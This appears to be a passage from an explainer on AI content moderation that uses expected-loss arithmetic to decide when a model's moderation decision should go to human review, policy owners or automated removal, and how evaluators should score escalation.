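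Whether to escalate also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving it up each count as a loss of 10 units, and a human review counts as a loss of 2. If there is a 60% chance that the chosen standard forbids a post, the expected loss is 4 for removing it and 6 for leaving it up, so review is the best choice if the reviewer is always right. At 95%, the expected loss from removal is 0.5, so the model should decide alone. With these numbers, review is worthwhile whenever the chance is between 20% and 80%.

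But reviewers of borderline satire aren't always right. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the expected loss from review is 2 + 3 = 5 units, which is more than the loss from letting the model remove the post. Human review helps only if the reviewer has something the model lacks, which for B might be knowledge of the minister's country or time to find the original post. The fake videos of the Scottish councillor and the health campaigner would have been good candidates for review, since no human at Meta looked at either until the Oversight Board took up the cases.

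D should go to whoever is responsible for the policy, who can decide the case, publish the reason and apply the decision to similar images, so that future cases of the same kind don't need individual review. More research won't settle a dispute about how much sexual humiliation a politician must accept, and another moderator would only add one more vote.

Evaluators should count escalation as an answer and report how often the model uses it, because a model that escalates everything makes no mistakes but saves no work. They should also record whether the post stays up while it awaits review. In the United States, a platform must take down a realistic version of D within 48 hours of a valid request, and a model that leaves the image up during review has temporarily decided to keep it.
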